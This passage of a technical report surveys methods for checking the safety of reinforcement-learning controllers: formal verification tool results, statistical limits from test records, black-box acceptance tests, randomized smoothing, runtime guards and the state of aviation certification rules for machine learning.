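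Long and colleagues then applied the method to policies already trained with other researchers' algorithms. One task was to swing up a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it must first swing back and forth. The other was to swing up a pole on a cart. The pendulum's state has two variables and the cart's has four, although the cart's controller receives five numbers because the angle is given as a sine and a cosine. The researchers tested PPO, SAC and TD-MPC (an algorithm that plans with a learned model) on the pendulum with M = 15, and SAC and TD-MPC on the cart with M = 20. PPO's cart policy was unstable from some starting states. The condition held at all 10,000 states sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 sampled for the cart.

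These test results are strong, but the word "certifying" in the title overstates them, because sampling can miss a small region where the condition fails. In four dimensions, a million points give only about 32 values per variable. The paper's formal proofs cover different controllers, which the researchers trained together with V so that a verifier could handle both. These controlled a pendulum, a vehicle following a path, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. With three steps instead of one, the region of pendulum states with proven stability more than doubled in volume, from 42.9 to 89.6. For the other two systems, the gain was about 10 per cent. The three-step proofs also took longer.

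The multi-step condition lets V rise temporarily, so a trajectory may leave the certified region before it returns. The proof checks that the intermediate states stay within a larger box, so an engineer who wants a safety guarantee has to make sure that this box contains no unsafe state. Long and colleagues have not applied the method to humanoids or robot hands, and they describe formal verification of trained policies with learned weights σ as still too demanding for existing tools.

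### What the tools can handle

Marzari and colleagues compare tools on a demanding step-wise task, finding all the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. On a network for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called PREMAP took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region without marking any safe inputs. An engineer could use this result to decide where the network needs more training, but not to show that an unmarked input is safe, because PREMAP missed 9.2 per cent of the unsafe region. A method based partly on sampling took 0.3 seconds and found about as much, with a small error.

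These figures provide little evidence about robots with continuous torques, because the comparison covers only single decisions by ReLU policies that choose from a list of actions. For multi-step verification, tool developers hold a yearly comparison on shared closed-loop problems, now in its eighth edition, so Marzari and colleagues are somewhat too pessimistic in reporting a lack of standard benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's 12 problems, which are the same as last year's. However, many of the controllers learned by imitating another controller, and the report describes only those for docking and navigation as products of reinforcement learning.

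These are some of CORA's results:

| Problem | State variables | Period covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone climbs to a set height | 12 | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Airplane stays within limits | 12 | 2 s | violation found | 7 s |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | 10 s | proved for a smaller initial set | 227 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 2.3 s |
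| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | undecided | 95 s |

The drone is the largest continuous-action system in the competition with a completed proof. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 units and updates its outputs 50 times during the five seconds. The proof covers every starting position and velocity within 0.4 of zero in each direction, but it assumes the drone starts exactly level and without rotation. The problem also omits wind and sensor errors.

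The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The docking problem has only four, and its simulated trajectories look stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the computed set "explodes over time". The problem covers a longer period, and its initial positions span 36 metres in each direction. For the cart, CORA's proof holds only when the initial set is shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each of the four variables, which leaves less than 3 per cent of its volume.

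The two navigation controllers show how sensitivity affects a proof. The robot, obstacle and goal are the same, but the developers trained one controller in the usual way and the other on whole sets of uncertain states, which makes it more robust. Both proofs succeeded, but the ordinary controller's proof needed repeated splitting and took about 180 times as long. A less sensitive actor produces a narrower range of actions from the same set of states, so less excess accumulates.

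Results also depend on how the model treats time. Akinwande and colleagues ran six tools on a discrete-time version of these problems, and none certified the drone, although CORA had done so in the continuous-time version. CLIPPER certified six of the eight properties that actually hold in the discrete-time version. Tools are still much faster than the early ones. On a four-variable vehicle model, OVERTVerify, a tool from 2022, needed 16,348 seconds, while CLIPPER needed 79 and CORA needed 13.

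Proving safety is much harder for a walking robot than for these systems. The body and twelve joints of ANYmal have 36 positions and velocities, three times as many as the drone, and the equations of motion change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. The controller that perceives terrain also has an internal memory. Marzari and colleagues explain that a proof must then cover every memory state the robot's history could have produced. Existing methods usually also include states that could never occur, which can lead to false alarms.

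### The proof needs a model but no reader

The drone's controller was verified without anyone having to understand how it works. The verifier needs the exact values of the network's roughly 9,300 weights and constants, the activation functions and the equations of motion. It processes every weight the same way, whether or not the weight has an interpretable meaning. Outsiders would therefore need access to the weights to produce such a proof, but they would not need to interpret them.

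People still have to decide what to prove by choosing the unsafe states, the initial states and the size of the sensor errors, which requires understanding the machine and its surroundings. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, the search for an input that violates the requirement. If verification finds no proof and falsification finds no violation, opacity becomes a practical nuisance, because an engineer can't read the weights to find out whether the controller is dangerous or the bounds are merely loose.

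The model is the more serious weakness, because the proof covers the machine only if the model is accurate enough. In the one-number example, the engineer can calculate how wrong the model can be before the controller becomes unsafe. If the true system is s′ = cs + u and the actor computes u = −0.7s, the state stays in [−1, 1] for every c between −0.3 and 1.7, so the assumed value of 1.2 leaves a fair margin. If c is 1.8, the deviation grows by 10 per cent at each step, and the original proof, though mathematically correct, does not apply.

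The engineer can also calculate how large the sensor errors can be without pushing the state out of [−1, 1]. As noted earlier, with c = 1.2, errors of up to ε can push the state from zero to at most 1.4ε. A state that starts in [−1, 1] therefore stays there if ε is at most 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Unlike a simulated attack, this calculation covers every sequence of errors within the limit.

For a real machine, the engineer must justify such limits by measurement. Wang and colleagues suggest learning a model from data and adding a bound on its error, but data from ordinary operation may not include the worst error. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, whereas real systems change over time. Allowing more error makes the proof apply to more machines, but it also enlarges every computed set and may make a proof impossible. Leaving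 an effect out of the model can be worse. The quadrotor controller that Kunapuli and colleagues trained with simple motors failed once the simulated motors had a realistic delay, and a proof based on the simple motors would not have revealed the problem.

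## Evidence from tests, runtime guards and regulators

Existing tools can't prove that a walking robot stays safe, so its manufacturer has to rely on other evidence. This is usually a record of tests, which supports an estimate of how often the robot fails.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit on p:

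(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were above 0.3 per cent, at least 95 per cent of such test series would have included a failure.

The limit holds only for conditions drawn the same way as in the tests. ANYmal's 1,000 trials with random pushes justify it for random pushes of those kinds, but a learned adversary restricted to the same maximum force made the robot fall every time. The limit also applies only to the tested network, so a developer who retrains it has to start counting trials again.

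For a machine in continuous use, a failure rate per hour is more informative. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so after T hours without a failure the 95 per cent upper limit on λ is about 3/T. ANYmal's mountain hike lasted 78 minutes without a fall, which alone rules out only rates above 2.3 falls per hour.

Aviation engineers aim to limit failures that could destroy an airliner to about one per billion flight hours. To support such a rate by testing alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand machines running day and night would take 34 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

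Simulation is faster, and a thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would finish in about four months. But the result would apply to the real system only if the simulator were accurate about events so rare that nobody has observed them. Even a much more ordinary omission can invalidate a result, as when the simulated quadrotor failed once its motors had a realistic delay.

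### An acceptance test for a sealed controller

A buyer may receive a controller only as a sealed program or an online service, with no access to its weights. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an acceptance test for this case. The buyer's simulator sends observations to the controller and carries out the actions it returns. An episode counts as a failure if the machine doesn't complete its task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds 100. Because incomplete tasks count as failures, a controller can't appear safe by ending every episode immediately.

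The test runs 10,000 episodes in each setting and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability, using a method that also works when some episodes fail. The controller passes if the limit is at most 5 per cent. Fewer episodes would often be enough. At 90 per cent confidence, 45 episodes suffice if none fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail.

Most of the experiments test each policy under nine combinations of observation and action noise. If each of nine independent limits had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 61 per cent. GS and colleagues therefore divide the 10 per cent by nine, using the standard Bonferroni correction, so that all nine limits hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

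They tested PPO and its predecessor TRPO, each with and without a penalty that training adjusts to keep the safety cost low. The tasks were a four-legged Ant with a speed limit, and a car and a simpler "point" robot that had to reach goals. Without any noise, these shares of episodes failed:

| Training method | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.1% | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| PPO with safety penalty | 80.9% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
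| TRPO | 99.9% | 19.7% | 12.3% |
| TRPO with safety penalty | 0.8% | 4.6% | 2.9% |

Only two of the twelve policies passed, one for Ant and one for the point robot, both trained with TRPO and the safety penalty. The plain TRPO policy for Ant completed its task in 98.5 per cent of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8 per cent, so it would have passed a test of task performance alone. GS and colleagues trained only one network per method and task, so the table is weak evidence of which method is generally safer.

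The car results show how much a verdict near the threshold depends on chance. The best policy had a failure rate of 4.6 per cent, but it failed the test because its corrected upper limit was 5.1 per cent. Without the correction, the limit would have been about 4.9 per cent and the policy would have passed. The policy failed with uniform noise added to its actions but passed with Gaussian noise, which is unlikely to have made the car safer. The paper's text describes this policy as unreliable when commands arrive late, but in the detailed results it passed at the longest delay.

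Noise in the observations caused far more failures than noise in the actions. Random errors scaled to 5 per cent of each input's range raised the failure rate of the approved Ant policy from 0.8 to 92 per cent, whereas action noise of the same relative size raised it to 13 per cent. This is strong evidence that the policy is sensitive to observation errors of that size, but a real sensor's errors may be far smaller.

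In a separate test, an attack that altered the observations by a nominal maximum of 6 per cent raised Ant's failure rate only to 3.1 per cent. Either the attack was weak or its limit used a different scale from the random noise, so this result doesn't establish the worst-case failure rate.

The test also gives a lower limit on the average reward, which is too loose to be useful here. On the point robot, the approved policy averaged 21.7, but the lower limit was −278. The formula subtracts

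(b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

where b − a is the range of returns considered possible, δ is the permitted chance of error and N is the number of episodes. The published figures imply a range of about 20,000. With 10,000 episodes and the corrected δ, the square root is 0.015, so the formula subtracts 300.

### Guarantees from added noise

An ordinary noise test covers only the noise it samples, but *randomized smoothing* uses such a test to obtain a guarantee against deliberately chosen errors. The program adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input at every step, in both testing and operation. If an adversary shifts the observation by an amount that is small relative to σ, the distributions of noisy observations before and after the shift overlap heavily, so the probability of any outcome can't change much.

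If a run succeeds with probability p under the added noise alone, it still succeeds under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and ε is the upper limit on the combined size of the adversary's errors over the whole run, √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …), where δₜ is the error at step t. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed probability is 91 per cent for ε = 0.1 and 63 per cent for ε = 0.2.

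Because ε limits the total size of the error over the whole run, the guarantee covers only very small persistent errors. If one input is wrong by the same amount for 1,000 steps, the total size is √1000, or about 32, times that amount. With a limit of 0.1, the constant error can therefore be at most 0.003, which is 3 per cent of the standard deviation of the noise the program already adds.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return instead of the probability of success. An earlier method divided the return into thresholds and bounded the chance of exceeding each one. *ReCePS* treats an attack as a change in the probability of each possible run, then calculates the lowest average return that any sufficiently small change could produce. The calculation reduces to choosing two numbers, and the paper reports tighter bounds than those from earlier methods. It also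 covers attacks on the actions.

None of this requires the network's weights. But the method estimates the average from sampled runs, so its guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence and only for the simulator or machine that produced the runs. The guarantee covers the actor with the added noise, so it no longer applies if an engineer turns the noise off. Mu and colleagues also assume an actor that picks from a list of actions. Even if the average return is within the limit, individual runs can be disastrous, unless the designer defines the return so that a safe run earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0.

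### Overriding the network

A *runtime guard* is a simple program that checks each action before the machine carries it out and overrides the actor if necessary. An engineer can then prove safety without analysing the network, because the proof concerns the actions the guard permits.

Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 3, and its actor chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. In the worst case, the actor accelerates fully in the next step, and the car covers 2.0 metres and reaches 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs another 41.2 metres to stop. The guard can therefore allow any action while the obstacle is more than 43.2 metres away, and it brakes at shorter distances. The car always has room to stop after each step, so it never hits the obstacle, even if the actor's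 output is random.

A guard can also make the smallest change to the action that keeps the system within its limits. In the unstable one-number system s′ = 1.2s + u, suppose the state s must stay between −1 and 1. At s = 0.9, the action u must be between −2.08 and −0.08. If the actor proposes 0.3, the guard applies −0.08, the nearest permitted value. For larger systems, engineers can define the permitted actions with a barrier function.

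The guard must intervene while recovery is still possible. If the motor in the one-number system can supply at most 0.1 in either direction, it can't stop a deviation larger than 0.5 from growing. The guard therefore has to keep the state between −0.5 and 0.5, although nothing harmful happens until the state reaches 1.

The satellite InnoCube has flown with a switching guard, the Safety Cage, which returns the satellite to its default PD controller if the telemetry leaves preset limits. Each run is also limited to 15 minutes, which bounds how long the actor can control the satellite. The design suits a satellite because it has nothing nearby to hit and can usually point the wrong way for a while without harm. The limits must still be tight enough for the PD controller to recover from any state the satellite can reach before the switch.

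A guard still needs a correct model and accurate sensors. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it will still be travelling at about 12 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle. If the distance sensor may read up to 2 metres too long, the engineer has to add 2 metres to the threshold. This correction is much easier to calculate than a network's response to the same error, but someone still has to determine the sensor's maximum error. A guard that used ANYmal's orientation estimate would receive the same 3° error as the actor.

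The fallback must also work, and a walking robot has no equivalent of brakes. If a guard intervenes mid-step, another controller has to keep the robot from falling. ANYmal fell on a wet whiteboard under its older model-based controller but kept walking under the learned one, so switching to the older controller there could have caused a fall. Frequent overrides also reduce performance, and a guard that returns control too early may switch back and forth. Separate thresholds for taking and returning control, like those for the Go2's camera, would reduce this switching.

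### What aviation regulators ask for

No test programme can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so aviation standards rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software. Trained networks fit these standards poorly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that engineers normally trace each part of a program to a written requirement, which they can't do for individual weights. Another standard check measures how much of the program the tests run. A single test can run 100 per cent of a neural network's program, even though it checks the network's response to only one observation.

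The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires what it calls *learning assurance*. An applicant must show, through planned and systematic work, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust, including to small changes in the input. The applicant must document the data and the training, test the network on independent data and give a numerical limit on how much worse it may perform on new inputs. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA doesn't specify which tools and processes to use.

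In its guidance, EASA also asks for explainability, but not for a network that people can read weight by weight. Developers and certifiers need enough technical information to justify the network's behaviour, while pilots and other users need explanations that help them act on its outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight into the network may not be achievable. An opaque network is therefore not automatically ruled out. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) says that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

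The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working case by case, and its 2024 roadmap sets out principles instead of detailed rules. Initial approvals will cover only "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed before use, and not "learning" systems, which keep changing. A controller trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would count as learned, so this distinction alone doesn't exclude it. In one early project, the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on the evidence needed for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. A pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and a failure would have only minor consequences.

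In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed properties for which applicants will need to set requirements and supply evidence. One is sensitivity, defined as the change in output when the input changes. Jacobians and Lipschitz constants measure this. A limit on sensitivity would be useful evidence about the network, but it wouldn't show that the aircraft is safe, since a controller can also respond too weakly.

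### Reinforcement learning in the rules

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is the draft of a joint industry standard that SAE International will publish under the first number and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, under the second. The draft limits the first issue to supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a correct answer, and to networks that don't change in operation. It leaves reinforcement learning to the second issue. The first issue also excludes the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, A and B, which apply when a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

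EASA is further along with reinforcement learning, though only in guidance. Its position in late 2026 and that of the other bodies is as follows:

| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | published March 2024 | acknowledged but not fully addressed |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | published 3 June 2026, comments due by 12 August | included |
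| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | published 10 November 2025, under review in September 2026 | to follow later |
| FAA roadmap | published 2024 | no detailed rules for any technique |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 | left to the second issue |

EASA (2026) said that Proposed Issue 03 also explores "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent. The rule proposal is narrower. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

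The joint standard was due to be published in June 2026 but has been delayed. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the new date and a separate report, due on 30 June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

A learned flight controller faces several barriers to approval because it is trained by reinforcement learning, may act without a human checking each decision, and could destroy the aircraft if it fails. EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, and no machine-learning components at levels A or B.

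Some existing requirements also make little sense for reinforcement learning. A certifier can check whether the labels in a supervised dataset are correct, but a robot's training run has no correct torque for each observation. The training program generates data that change with the policy. A certifier would instead have to examine the reward, the simulator and the range of randomised conditions.

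Ground robots fall under different rules. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and to assess such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. Whether the requirement applies depends on what the learned part does. If a conventional guard handles emergency stops and keeps the robot away from people, an actor that only makes the robot walk appears to fall outside the requirement, although the manufacturer must still show that the whole machine is safe.
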